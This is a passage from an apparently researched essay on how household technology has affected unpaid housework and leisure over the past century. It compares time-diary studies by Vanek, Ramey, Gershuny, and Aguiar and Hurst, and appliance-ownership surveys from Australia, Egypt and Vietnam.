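The Rameys attribute the increase to competition for university places. As more teenagers applied to selective universities, parents spent more time on the lessons and activities that might help a child get in. Graduates increased their hours most because they could do this more effectively. The Rameys also compared the United States with Canada, where universities are less sharply ranked, and found no similar increase among Canadian graduate mothers. This fits their explanation well, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

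Ideas of good parenting may also have changed. Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, links higher expectations of parents to smaller families and rising inequality. Ishizuka (2019), in *Social Class, Gender, and Contemporary Parenting Standards in the United States*, asked more than 3,600 American parents to judge descriptions of how other parents behaved. Parents of all social classes favoured the time-intensive approach to about the same degree. A shared norm can help explain why all groups increased their hours, but it doesn't explain why graduates did so most, unless they had more money or more flexible jobs that helped them meet it.

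Parents may also simply enjoy the time, but the evidence for this is weaker. Surveys in which people ranked child care below cooking count against it, though they predate the increase and don't separate reading bedtime stories from changing nappies. *Parental Education and Parental Time with Children* (Guryan, Hurst and Kearney, 2008) found that graduate mothers spent about 4.5 hours a week more on child care than mothers with no more than a high-school education, while leisure and housework time fell as education rose. If child care were just another pleasure, time spent on it should have fallen too.

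Competition for university places seems the best explanation for the gap between graduates and others, although most of the support for it comes from a single study. If this explanation is right, much of the extra time is a loss for parents as a group. Sterilizing a bottle protects a baby whatever other parents do, but when the number of places at selective universities is fixed, one child's admission means another child misses out. Parents who used AI to save an hour of housework might spend it on coaching because other parents were doing so, and none of them would have more free time.

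## A century of time diaries: what happened to women's and men's hours

Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether women's hours of unpaid work fell as machines spread through American homes. Much of the evidence comes from old diaries. With money from the Purnell Act of 1925, researchers around the United States asked more than 3,000 housewives, many of them on farms, to record everything they did for seven days. In a 1973 dissertation and a 1974 article, Joann Vanek compared twelve of these studies with a national survey from 1965. Ramey recounts that Vanek was surprised to find that housewives spent slightly more time on unpaid work in the mid-1960s than in the 1920s.

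### The same total, made up of different chores

Ramey's own comparison of the 1920s with 1965 gives almost identical totals. Households in all three groups averaged just over four people, so differences in family size can't explain the similarity.

| Housewives' hours a week | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and clearing up | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
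| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothing care, including sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Care work | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel, other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Town housewives in 1965 spent eight hours less on food and clothes than those in the 1920s, but six hours more on shopping, household management and travel. Cowan's figures for laundry hardly changed over the same period, so most of the time saved on clothes probably came from less sewing and mending. Families were buying things they used to make, which added to the time spent shopping.

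Some economists dismissed Vanek's result because the early diarists were not a national sample. Glen Cain suggested in 1984 that the busiest women might not have answered, that farm wives of higher status might do less housework, and that the sampled families might have had fewer children than usual. Ramey replied that busy people are the most likely to answer time surveys. The worries about status and children were more reasonable, but Keith Bryant later adjusted for education, family size and place of residence, and this lowered the 1920s average by about three hours, which makes a large fall before 1965 even less likely.

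### Hours fall after 1965

Vanek's comparison ended just before hours began to drop. Gershuny and Robinson (1988), in *Historical changes in the household division of labor*, used three American surveys, from 1965, 1975 and 1985, and three British ones, from 1961, 1974 and 1984. Over those years more women took jobs, more men lost them and families became smaller, so they compared people in equivalent circumstances. Women in the 1980s still did substantially less housework than similar women in the 1960s, while men did a little more. Surveys from Canada, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway showed a similar pattern.

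The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported Robinson's averages for housework in the United States. Women did 27 hours a week in 1965, 21.7 in 1975 and 19.5 in 1985, and men did 4.6, 7 and 9.8 in the same years. These figures are much lower than those in the table above because they include women with jobs and appear to leave out child care and shopping.

Some writers missed the decline in housewives' hours. Cowan wrote in American Heritage that the average housewife worked 50 to 60 hours a week, the same as half a century earlier. Ramey's figure from time diaries is about 42 hours a week for married women without jobs in 1985.

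### How Ramey reconstructed the century

Hours could have stayed flat until 1965 and fallen afterwards, but those two findings don't give a history of everyone's hours. Ramey set out to compile one that included men, children, older people and women with jobs as well as housewives.

For housewives before 1965 she started from a 1920s study in Oregon by Maud Wilson. The individual diaries no longer exist, but Wilson had published hundreds of tables of averages for small groups, such as farm wives whose youngest child was a baby. Ramey ran a regression on 25 of these groups, covering 442 women, to estimate how many weekly hours went with each characteristic:

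Hours = 44.1 + 1.9 × (number of children) + 16.9 (if the youngest is under 1) + 6.9 (if the youngest is 1 to 5) + 6.1 (if she had eight years of schooling or less)

Ramey then put national averages, mostly from the census, into this equation. The typical married woman without a job in 1900 had 1.94 children and, Ramey assumed, a 95 percent chance of having left school by the eighth grade. For her, the equation gives 58 hours a week. By 1960 the figures were 1.51 children and 32 percent, which gives 52.5 hours. For the years from 1965 onwards, Ramey used national diary surveys directly.

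The method assumes that appliances made no difference before 1965 to women with the same family and schooling, which is close to the question in dispute. Ramey therefore tested it in both directions. The Oregon equation predicts 52.5 hours for 1960, and the 1965 survey found 51.8. An equation estimated from the 1965 survey predicts 51.8 hours for Wilson's women, who did 52.7. The method also worked reasonably well outside the white families Wilson studied. For 80 black homemakers in Mississippi in 1943, most of whom had no water supply in the house, the equation predicted 52 hours and the diaries showed 53.

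These checks make the flat line between the 1920s and 1965 quite convincing. The estimate for 1900 is less certain. In the equation, housewives' time falls by 5.5 hours between 1900 and 1960, and rising education accounts for nearly four of those hours. But the effect of schooling is estimated so imprecisely that the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one twice as large as the estimate.

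The evidence for other groups is thinner. Single women with jobs did only about seven hours a week in the early 1930s because nearly all of them lived with relatives or in boarding houses, where somebody else cooked and cleaned. By 1965 they did 17 hours a week. For men, Ramey relied mainly on records that wives kept in the 1920s, which showed husbands doing two or three hours a week, and she assumed the figure had been no higher in 1900.

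| Unpaid work, hours a week | Women 18–64 | Men 18–64 | Everyone 18–64 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 24.7 | 16.4 |
| 1930 | 43.2 | 6.0 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| 1965 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
| 1975 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| 1985 | 28.4 | 13.9 | 21.3 | 17.0 |
| 2005 | 29.3 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 18.5 |

Women's hours of unpaid domestic and care work fell by about six between 1900 and 1965 and by nearly 12 more by 2005. Men's rose by 13 between 1900 and 2005. The average for working-age adults barely changed. The average for the whole population rose by two hours, largely because children do little of this work and their share of the population fell from 40 to 25 percent. Hours per household fell by 38 percent, but household size fell by 44 percent.

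Ramey also tried higher 1900 estimates for everyone except housewives, such as doubling employed men's hours. Together, these changes would raise the 1900 average for working-age adults by 2.6 hours a week, so the fall over the century would be about four hours instead of 1.5. That is still small given how much household technology changed, from coal stoves to microwaves.

### Where the 42-hour fall came from

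Many economists had believed the drop was much larger. The economic historian Stanley Lebergott put the fall in housewives' work at about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966, and others repeated his numbers. Ramey went back to his sources, which included a 1917 dissertation by John Leeds, who had asked 60 fairly well-off families in Pennsylvania how long their housework took. The housewives estimated 56 hours a week for themselves. Hired help and other family members added 46 hours, for a household total of 102. Lebergott had treated the household total as the housewife's own time.

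His other source was the writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had made up the hours for a hypothetical example. Leeds's correct figure of 56 hours is close to the 56.7 that Ramey's equation gives for housewives in 1910, although Leeds relied on people's recollections in Pennsylvania and Ramey used Oregon diaries and the census.

Paid servants did part of the 46 hours of work, and national statistics already counted their part as paid work. Averaged over all American households, servants' time fell from about eight hours a week in 1900 to one in 1950. This fits Cowan's account of housewives losing their helpers. Two wives in the 1920s told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid."

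### Gershuny and Harms return to the original diaries

Vanek and Ramey both worked from published averages of the early diaries. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, used the many original diaries that had survived in the US National Archives, with names and addresses. They matched more than 93 percent of the diarists to their entries in the 1920 or 1930 census, and could then compare individual rural women with those in later surveys, over a span of 85 years.

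They found a continuing decline in cooking and cleaning, partly offset by more child care and shopping, and concluded that Vanek had been wrong. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because it depends partly on which chores count. In Ramey's comparison, farm housewives in the 1920s spent a total of 44 hours a week on food, cleaning and clothing care, while housewives in 1965 spent 33. Time spent on these traditional chores fell a lot before 1965, but there was almost no fall once shopping, driving and child care are included. The wider measure is the right one for studying free time, because shopping is no more restful than cooking.

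Gershuny and Harms also asked why hours had changed, using an Oaxaca decomposition. This splits the change in an average into a part due to people's changing characteristics and a part due to people with the same characteristics behaving differently. In one standard form:

Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀ = (X̄₁ − X̄₀)β₀ + X̄₁(β₁ − β₀)

Here Ȳ is average hours, X̄ is the average of characteristics such as the number of children or having a job, β is the hours associated with each characteristic, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates. If women did less housework only because they had fewer children, the whole change would be in the first term. Gershuny and Harms found most of the change in the second term, which they call "behavioural", and attribute part of that term to labour-saving technology.

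That last step is an interpretation, because the second term combines everything the characteristics don't capture, including washing machines, frozen dinners and changed attitudes to dusting. The result is good evidence that smaller families and women's jobs don't explain most of the long-run change, but much weaker evidence about the effect of machines.

### The record since 2003

Annual diary surveys began in the United States in 2003. Milkie, Sayer, Nomaguchi and Yan (2025) used them to follow married people up to 2023. Women's housework, apart from shopping, fell from 18.5 to 17.7 hours a week and men's rose from 10.1 to 11.2, according to Science News' *Married men are doing more cleaning and laundry than in the past*. The article describes these totals as including child care, but they are too low for that. The change was larger for cooking, cleaning and laundry, on which wives spent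 4.2 times as long as husbands at the start and 2.5 times as long at the end.

The causes seem to differ by sex. University of Maryland's *Differential convergence in twenty-first-century gender gaps in home tasks* reports that changes in the population explain most of the fall in women's housework, because there are more younger wives with degrees, who do less of it. These changes do not explain the rise among men, so the researchers suspect new habits or norms. The pandemic may have contributed to that rise. The Society Pages' *Housework Gender Expectations in American Households* (2025) recounts that both sexes did more housework in 2020, and that by 2023 women had returned to their earlier level but men had not. Wives still did more child care than husbands, at 1.8 hours a day compared with 1 hour, but the gap was the smallest in 60 years.

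Newer figures for everyone aged 15 or over are less encouraging, because the gap between women and men was about the same in 2025 as in 2007. They cover what the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls household activities, which include cooking, cleaning, repairs, gardening, pets and paperwork but not shopping or care. The bureau's *Household Activities* table for 2007 gives averages of 133 minutes a day for women and 86 for men, a gap of 47 minutes. In 2025 women averaged 143 minutes and men 95, a gap of 48 minutes.

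Men did take on more of the daily chores over those years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the share who cooked or cleaned up on a given day rose from 35 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2017 and 58 percent in 2025. The gap between women and men in cooking, cleaning and laundry narrowed from 68 minutes a day to 55. But the extra time men spent on everything else in the category also fell, from 21 minutes a day to about 7, so the overall gap barely changed.

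Changes of a few minutes should be read cautiously, because women's average dropped by 5 minutes and men's by 8 between 2007 and 2008 alone. The population has also aged, and people over 65 do more of this work than younger adults. Older surveys are noisier. The Society Pages' *Interpreting changing household patterns* (2015) notes that the 1998 survey covered only about 1,000 people, so an apparent stall in men's housework after that year may not have happened.

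### Women doing less, or men doing more

The gap between women's and men's hours can close because women do less or because men do more, and the balance between the two has changed several times. The rows up to 2005 use Ramey's estimates for all unpaid work among people aged 18 to 64. The last row uses the housework totals for married people that Science News reported.

| Period | Gap, hours a week | Change for women | Change for men |
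|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1965 | 42.9 to 29.7 | −5.9 | +7.3 |
| 1965–1985 | 29.7 to 14.5 | −12.5 | +2.7 |
| 1985–2005 | 14.5 to 12.5 | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| 2003–2023, married, housework only | 8.4 to 6.5 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

Women's falling hours account for somewhat more than half of the narrowing of the gap between women's and men's hours over the 20th century, and for most of it in the two decades when the gap closed fastest. On Robinson's narrower measure, men's rising hours account for a larger share in those decades, about 5 of the nearly 13 hours. Since 1985 men have contributed more to the narrowing than women, but the gap has closed much more slowly. The rise in men's hours before 1965 is the least certain of these figures because there are few records about husbands from that time.

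Many women also took jobs over these years. Ramey's averages imply that about 43 percent of women aged 18 to 64 had a job in 1965 and 67 percent in 2005. Women with jobs did 25 fewer hours of unpaid work than women without them in 1965, and 15 fewer in 2005. The move into jobs arithmetically accounts for between 3.5 and 6 of the nearly 12 hours by which women's average fell. A woman who took a 40-hour job and did 25 fewer hours of unpaid work had less free time than before.

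Both women and men seem to have gained some time at first. Total hours of paid work and housework fell substantially for both between 1965 and 1985, according to the University of Michigan's *U.S. husbands are doing more housework while wives are doing less*. The total rose between 1989 and 1999, by 8 percent for men and 2 percent for women, because both did more paid work. The figures for the 1990s come from recall questions rather than diaries.

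### Why dates can't settle what the machines did

Electricity, running water and the main appliances spread mostly between 1900 and 1950. Women's hours fell by about five over those 50 years, then by almost nine in the ten years after 1965. This timing fits poorly with the "engines of liberation" account, which Ramey rejected.

But the national trend doesn't show that the machines saved no time. Over the same decades, servants were disappearing and standards of housework were rising. A housewife in 1950 who had to meet the new standards with a washtub could have needed far more than 52 hours a week. We can't work out how many from the national trend, because it includes no comparison without the machines.

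The drop after 1965 is just as hard to explain. Measurement doesn't seem to be the cause, since John Robinson worked on both the 1965 and 1975 surveys and tried to keep the categories comparable. Women taking jobs doesn't fully explain it either, because married women without jobs cut their unpaid work by eight hours a week in that decade, and by seven after Ramey adjusted for children and education. Clothing care fell by three hours, cooking and clearing up by two, and shopping, management and other work by 1.6, while child care didn't change.

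Ramey asked whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester had done more to reduce housework than washing machines and vacuum cleaners, but she did not settle the question. Time spent on clothing care fell most, which fits with polyester needing little ironing. If they did, some of the largest savings came from products that removed a step, and these are easy to miss in a history of appliances. But the contraceptive pill and the women's movement arrived in the same years, and either could have changed how much housework women were willing to do.

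The effect of chatbots is also hard to isolate in recent diaries. Americans spent more time on household activities in 2025 than in 2007, but over those years there was a pandemic, more people began working at home and the population aged. Chatbots could have saved people several minutes a day without a noticeable change in the averages.

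## Which income groups gained time

The averages for all women combine housewives who had lost a maid with housewives who never had one. Income affects how much time a household gains from a machine because it determines when the household can buy one and whether the machine replaces the family's own work or a paid worker's. It also determines whether the family can save time without a machine by paying for a service, such as a cleaner or a restaurant meal.

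### Waiting for the machine

In the model by Greenwood and colleagues, appliance prices fall by about 8 percent a year. At that rate, a household that can pay only half of today's price waits about eight years, and one that can pay a quarter waits nearly 17. If the equipment would save six hours a week, a woman who washes by hand for eight years spends about 2,500 extra hours on washing.

Real delays could be longer, because a washing machine also needs water and electricity. Ramey reports that only 2 of the 39 poorest black families in the 1943 study of small Mississippi towns had a kitchen sink, although running water had been spreading through American homes for four decades. The sample was small and came from a poor region, so the usual delay was probably shorter.

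### Losing the laundress

Suppose two families each have one load of laundry a week. In trials with farm wives in 1945–46, electrical equipment cut the time to wash and iron such a load to about two and a half hours. In the poorer family, the wife has always done the laundry herself, and the equipment saves her six hours a week. The richer family has always paid a laundress. When the laundress leaves and the wife does the laundry with the same equipment, she loses two and a half hours a week. Her family saves the laundress's wages, and the laundress has to find other work.

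Diaries from the 1920s and 1930s suggest how much work richer families would have taken on if they lost their hired help. Ramey cites a US Department of Agriculture comparison of highly educated city households, three quarters of which had hired help, with rural households, nine in ten of which had none. Counting everyone's hours, including the help's, the city households put about 20 more hours a week into housework and care. The city wives, who were graduates of elite colleges, did slightly fewer hours than other housewives, so other people must have done the extra work. If the help left and the family wanted to keep the same standards, machines would have had to save at least 20 hours a week before the wife gained any time.

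The 20 hours show that families with help got more done and also passed some of the wife's work to someone else. They don't measure the effect of hiring a maid, because city graduates and farm families also differed in many other ways.

Poorer families bought some services too. Around 1900, according to the Lynds, only working-class families bought their bread instead of baking it, and studies of wage-earners' budgets found a monotonous diet with many ready-made foods, such as sausages and canned goods. Buying bread saved working-class women time without requiring new kitchen equipment.

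### Equal hours in unequal homes

Ramey found little evidence that poorer wives did more unpaid work than richer ones, although many researchers had assumed they did. Vanek saw no relationship between income and housework among rural families in the 1920s and 1930s. In the 1965 national survey, housewives in the poorest quarter of households did as many hours as those in the richest quarter, even after Ramey adjusted for the number and age of their children. In the Mississippi towns, black and white homemakers both did about 53 hours a week.

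Ramey's explanation is that poorer families produced less at home. They lived in smaller homes with less to clean, and those in apartments had no house to paint or repair. Clean clothes and well-cared-for children were luxuries many could not afford. A woman who had to fetch water could spend 53 hours on housework and still have a dirtier home than a neighbour with a tap.

When a poorer housewife got running water and a washer, she could keep the time saved as free time or use it to catch up with her neighbour. The equal hours in 1965 suggest that poorer housewives did not end up with more free time than richer ones. This evidence is fairly weak because the earlier comparison covers only rural families.

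### Leisure by education, 1965 to 2003

Most long-run evidence since 1965 compares people by education, which researchers use as a rough guide to income. Aguiar and Hurst (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, linked five American diary surveys covering about 27,600 people aged 21 to 65 who had not retired. They used four definitions of leisure:

- The narrowest covers television, socializing, sport, reading and hobbies, along with gardening, pets and playing with children.
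- The second adds sleep, meals and personal care.
- The third, which they preferred, adds the rest of child care.
- The broadest covers everything except paid work and housework.

The narrowest measure of leisure comes closest to free time, since most child care counts as work under Reid's test. By this measure, leisure rose by 6.4 hours a week for men and 3.8 for women between 1965 and 2003, after adjusting for age, education and whether people had children. By the third measure, it rose by 7.9 hours for men and 6.0 for women. These figures come from the 2006 draft by Aguiar and Hurst. The published article gives ranges of roughly 6 to 9 hours for men and 4 to 8 for women.

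Men gained leisure because they did less paid work, even though they did more housework. Women gained leisure because their housework fell by more than their paid work rose. Women with jobs and women without them each gained about ten hours of leisure on the third measure. The average gain across all women was smaller because the share with jobs rose from 48 to 74 percent, and women with jobs had about 21 fewer hours of leisure than those without. Married women gained 3 or 4 hours, while single women gained about 15.

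In 1965, people with and without education beyond high school had almost the same leisure time, differing by less than an hour and a half among both men and women. By 2003, the less educated clearly had more. The table uses the third measure, so its totals include sleep, meals and child care. It leaves out students and does not adjust for age or children.

| Hours a week | Leisure in 2003 | Change in leisure since 1965 | Change in paid work | Change in housework |
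|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high school or less | 114.0 | +10.0 | −14.4 | +4.0 |
| Men, more education | 107.2 | +4.5 | −8.5 | +3.3 |
| Women, high school or less | 116.5 | +6.4 | +3.5 | −11.5 |
| Women, more education | 112.0 | +3.4 | +8.2 | −12.6 |

Less educated people gained more leisure than the more educated because of differences in paid work. Less educated women increased their paid hours by less, and less educated men cut theirs by more. Household machines can't explain the gap, because housework fell slightly more among more educated women.

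The group with no education beyond high school also shrank, from 73 percent of the sample in 1965 to 42 percent in 2003, so its later members may have been more disadvantaged. But Aguiar and Hurst also found that leisure became more unequal across the whole population, rising by about half an hour a week at the 10th percentile, 4.4 hours at the median and 12.8 hours at the 90th percentile. The people with the least leisure seem to have gained almost nothing. However, each person reported on a single day, so these percentiles partly reflect the difference between working days and days off.

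### Chosen leisure and lost work

Someone who loses a job has more free time but may not want it. In *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, Aguiar and Hurst (2008) tested how much of the leisure gap between more and less educated men came from lost work. They counted sleep, meals and personal care as leisure, but not child care, gardening or pet care. By this definition, men gained about five hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003–05 and women gained three, nearly all of it before 1985. After 1985, men who had not finished high school gained eight hours a week, while male college graduates lost six.

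Over those years, the share of men with a job fell from 89 to 83 percent among those with no education beyond high school, and from 94 to 92 percent among the rest. To measure what this contributed, Aguiar and Hurst used a decomposition like the one Gershuny and Harms applied to housework:

Y_L − Y_H = Σ w_L(x_L − x_H) + Σ (w_L − w_H)x_H

Here Y is average leisure, and L and H stand for less and more educated men. Each sum covers men with jobs and men without. For each education group, w is the share of men with a given employment status, and x is their average leisure. The first sum compares the leisure of less and more educated men with the same employment status. The second measures the effect of the two groups' different employment rates.

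In 1985, less educated men had 2.2 more hours of leisure a week than more educated men. By 2003–05, the gap had grown by 5.3 hours, to 7.5. Differences in employment rates explained 2.4 hours of the 2003–05 gap, but only 1.1 to 1.4 hours of its growth since 1985.

Less educated men gained 2.5 hours of leisure after 1985, and 2.0 of those hours came from more of them being out of work. The other half of the widening gap between the two groups came from men with more education, who lost 2.8 hours of leisure, partly because they spent more time on child care, care of adults and gardening.

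Among men with jobs, the less educated worked about an hour a week less than the more educated but had four hours more leisure. They also did less housework, child care and study, and watched about four hours more television. Their extra leisure looks more like a choice, though tiredness after physical work could also explain it.

More free time isn't always a benefit, since some people have it because a disability keeps them out of work. Less educated men in this position had 144 hours of leisure a week, compared with 104 for less educated men with jobs. About 90 percent of the hours the disabled men no longer worked had become leisure. Unemployed men with the same education spent about half of the hours they no longer worked on leisure and another fifth on housework.

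The quality of leisure may also have diverged. Sevilla, Gimenez-Nadal and Gershuny (2012), in *Leisure Inequality in the United States*, used the order of activities in the diaries to measure how much leisure was uninterrupted, how much people spent with others and how much they combined with other activities. They found that as less educated people gained leisure, its quality fell relative to that of other people's leisure.

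Later estimates show little further rise in the average. Boppart and Ngai (2019), in *Leisure Inequality*, extended the narrowest measure to 2013, when it was 35.4 hours a week, up from 30.9 in 1965 but close to its 2003 level. Ramey and Francis (2009), by contrast, estimated that Americans aged 25 to 54 gained five hours of leisure between 1900 and 1980 and had lost them again by 2005. The estimates differ partly because Ramey and Francis count most child care as work.

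Economists have offered explanations for the education gap that don't depend on washing machines. In the model in *Rising inequality and trends in leisure* (Boppart and Ngai, 2021), growing differences in earning power make leisure more expensive for high earners. Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), quoted in *The price of leisure and the demand to work*, attribute much of the gap to diverging prices for the kinds of recreation that different groups buy. Both results come from models, so they show that each explanation could work, but they don't rule out others.

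### The people paid to do the work

If a robot replaces four hours of human cleaning a week, a family that used to do the cleaning itself gains up to four hours. If the family used to pay a cleaner, it saves money but no time, and the cleaner loses four hours' pay.

The International Labour Organization estimates that about 80 million people were domestic workers in 2025, up from 75.6 million in 2019 (Global Issues, *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds*, 2026). Women made up 77 percent of them, and more than four in five had informal jobs. Their monthly pay averaged 53 percent of other employees' pay, and the gap had widened since 2019. More than a third worked at least 49 hours a week, while others had too few hours and moved between several households to make a living.

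Losing paid domestic work would affect women far more in some regions than in others. ILO (2021) estimated that domestic work provided a third of women's employment in the Arab States and 11 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only 1.6 percent in Europe and Central Asia. WIEGO, a research network on informal work, reports that cleaning and helping make up at least 80 percent of women's paid domestic work in all but a few countries. Home robots are more likely to replace cleaning and helping than direct care, which accounts for 20 percent of women's paid domestic work in the United States.

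Low wages protect some of these jobs for now. The hypothetical 6,000-dollar robot cost about 23 dollars for each hour saved, so a family would save money by keeping a cleaner who charges less. WIEGO's *Domestic Workers in the World* reports that 82 percent of domestic workers are in developing and emerging countries, where many charge far less than 23 dollars an hour. Robots would probably replace cleaners first in rich countries with high wages.

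Little direct evidence exists on how automation affects demand for domestic workers. Their share of world employment stayed at about 2.2 percent between 2019 and 2025, with no sign of a global decline, but this figure doesn't separate households that bought machines from those that didn't. American history is also inconclusive, because the spread of appliances could be either a cause or a result of the decline in servants. Demand could even rise if better equipment let cleaners do more in an hour and this led families to hire more cleaning.

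Many domestic workers have long hours and low pay, so they have little time for their own housework and would be among the last to afford a robot. If a robot took a cleaner's job, her time diary would show more free time.

### Missing incomes and missing helpers

The early diaries are not enough to show whether poorer women did more unpaid work than richer ones. In Maud Wilson's Oregon study, less educated women did more hours of unpaid work, but the study had no income data, and Vanek found no difference when she compared women by income. Leeds's survey can't show this either, because it left out families earning less than 1,000 dollars a year and those in big-city tenements.

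Later surveys have gaps too. The one from the early 1990s recorded education but not income. Since 2003, researchers have been able to link Americans' time diaries to their earnings, which helps with recent comparisons but not with those going back to when appliances arrived. The surveys also tend to miss people away on holiday, and Aguiar and Hurst cite evidence that people with higher wages take more holiday. The leisure gap between high and low earners may therefore be smaller than the diaries show, although holiday time changed by similar amounts for more and less educated employed men between 1976 and 2001.

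Most of these surveys also interview only one adult per household and leave out the hours of cleaners and babysitters. Suppose a woman does 20 hours of housework a week both before and after her family replaces its cleaner with a robot. Her diary would look the same as that of a woman who did 20 hours throughout and had neither a cleaner nor a robot. To see who gained or lost time, researchers would need to record the family's income, equipment and paid help before and after the purchase.

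## Comparing homes that have a machine with homes that do not

Some surveys record both which appliances a household owns and how its members spend their time. Researchers can use them to compare the hours of housework done by women who have a dishwasher with those done by women in the same country and year who don't. This comparison gives a better estimate of the machine's effect than a national trend does. But families choose whether to buy a dishwasher, and those that buy one may have had either more or less housework than other families beforehand.

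### How a machine that saves time can seem to add work

Suppose a washing machine saves any family three hours a week, and large families buy one while small families don't. Without the machine, a large family would spend 12 hours a week on laundry and a small one 6. With it, the large family spends 9 hours, so a survey would find owners doing three hours more laundry than non-owners. In general:

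Owners' hours − non-owners' hours = effect of the machine on owners + difference without the machine

In the example, this is −3 + 6 = 3. Economists call the last term selection bias, and it can go in either direction. Large families and people with high standards have more housework and more reason to buy machines, which makes the machines appear to save no time or even add work. Richer families can pay for cleaners and restaurant meals as well as machines, which makes their machines appear to save more time than they do. The same problem would arise in comparing people who plan meals with a chatbot and people who don't.

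Researchers can adjust for selection by comparing families of similar size and income, but few surveys measure how clean people want their floors to be. Households in which women do a lot of unpaid work may also be more inclined to buy appliances, a problem that Assaad and Ragab (2026) warn of in *Household Appliances, Infrastructural Services, and Married Women's Unpaid Care Work in Egypt*.

Strober and Weinberg (1980), in *Strategies Used by Working and Nonworking Wives to Reduce Time Pressures*, found that among wives with similar incomes and at a similar stage of family life, having a job made no significant difference to owning a dishwasher or a microwave. One might have expected women with jobs to buy more of these labour-saving machines.

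In *Understanding The Second Shift*, Beltran-Figueroa reports that women in Colombia with jobs, more education and higher household incomes were more likely to use household machines. She compared owners with non-owners in a 2020–21 survey and found no significant reduction in women's housework. She also cites an earlier finding that people with a washing machine spend almost twice as long on laundry as people without one. The group without a machine includes people who send their washing out and spend little time on laundry, so this finding doesn't show that a machine doubles the work.

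### The Australian dispute

The best-known study of this kind is *Appliances and their Impact* by Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2003), which a sociology journal published in 2004. They noted that the researchers debating Vanek's finding of constant hours had no data on appliance ownership and had used the passage of time as a proxy. They drew on Australia's 1997 Time Use Survey, which had both time diaries and an inventory of each household's appliances. They found that the machines rarely reduced women's unpaid work and in some cases were associated with more of it. New technology also seemed to do little to change how women and men divided the work.

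*The Effects of Time-Saving Technology Use on Household Time Allocation* (Komatsu, 2026) reports that they attributed this to rising standards. The evidence was indirect. Time spent on housework, child care and shopping varied very little between households with very different incomes, which suggests that richer families were producing more at home instead of working less. Ramey's finding that rich and poor American housewives worked equal hours at home in 1965 fits the same explanation, although neither study measured how clean people's clothes were.

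Gershuny, who had argued that technology did reduce women's housework, replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004). He wrote that the three researchers had acknowledged the risk of mistaking differences between people for changes in behaviour over time, but had made that mistake anyway. He also denied that the Australian data were unique. Many diary surveys since 1980 had recorded household equipment, but researchers seldom used the information because it was hard to interpret.

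Gershuny was right that when women with a certain appliance do more housework, larger families or higher standards could explain the difference at least as well as the appliance could. But his objection doesn't show that machines save time. These differences between households could be masking a large saving in the Australian data, or there could be no saving at all. The survey is still good evidence for the narrower claim that Australian women in well-equipped homes generally did not have less unpaid work than other women.

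Even a comparison without selection bias would not settle Vanek and Gershuny's argument about change over generations. A washing machine may save a family six hours a week at today's standards, but if the grandparents washed fewer clothes by hand and spent as long on laundry as the family does now, the family has gained no time compared with them. The six hours would still matter to someone deciding whether to buy a machine today.

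### Appliances and rubbish collection in Egypt

Assaad and Ragab made a similar comparison using one-day diaries that Egyptians completed with an interviewer in 2023. Married women did 287 minutes of housework a day and married men did 49. For 12,979 married women aged 15 to 64, they estimated how housework time differed between those with and without each appliance, holding the other appliances constant. They then also adjusted for age, education, family members, income and neighbourhood.

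| Appliance | Homes owning it | Difference in housework, minutes a day | Difference after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooker or stove | 94.5% | −42 | −38 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 22.4% | −20 | −10 |
| Automatic washing machine | 32.9% | −13 | −3 |
| Freezer | 28.5% | −8 | −4 |
| Water heater | 68.4% | −6 | +2 |
| Mixer or grinder | 92.1% | +11 | +4 |
| Microwave oven | 12.9% | +7 | +15 |
| Fridge | 97.9% | +25 | +17 |
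| Dishwasher | 1.7% | −3 | +22 |

After full adjustment, only the figures for cookers, vacuum cleaners and microwaves are clearly different from zero. The washing machine's apparent saving fell from 13 minutes to 3, so most of it seems to have come from other differences between the households. But among the 1,320 women who worked outside the home, having an automatic washing machine was associated with about 26 minutes less housework a day. These women may have had less time to do extra laundry. The researchers tested nine appliances in three groups of women, however, so a few large differences could be due to chance.

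Cookers show the largest saving, at 38 minutes, but only about 7 of those minutes came from cooking, while some 23 came from cleaning. Less soot is unlikely to explain the cleaning time, since almost every home in the survey could already cook with gas or electricity. The 5.5 percent of homes without a cooker seem more likely to have differed in other ways that the adjustment missed. The figure for microwaves has the same problem. Their owners spent about 18 minutes more on cleaning and hardly any more on cooking, though a microwave adds little to clean.

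Assaad and Ragab also studied local services such as rubbish collection and sewers. They measured each service by the share of homes in the village or neighbourhood that had it. This avoids some selection bias, because a family's workload may affect whether it connects to a service, but few Egyptian families move house. After adjustment, women in places where every home had rubbish collection did about 21 minutes less housework a day than women in places where no home had it. For sewers, the difference was 31 minutes before adjustment but only 4 after.

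The result for rubbish collection would matter for poorer households, since a public service could save them time without their having to buy anything. However, when the researchers compared individual homes with and without collection, the difference was only 2.5 minutes. Part of the 21 minutes could come from living on a cleaner street or from other advantages of places with good services, and the study can't separate the two.

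### Wives and husbands in Vietnam

One way to reduce selection bias is to compare two people in the same home. Vu (2016), in *Home appliances and gender gap of time spent on unpaid housework*, did this for 36,480 Vietnamese couples in a 2008 survey. Interviewers asked each person how many hours a day they had spent on housework, on average, over the past year. Vu used household fixed effects, which give every household its own constant, c:

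Wife's hours = c + δ + βG + her other characteristics

Husband's hours = c + his other characteristics

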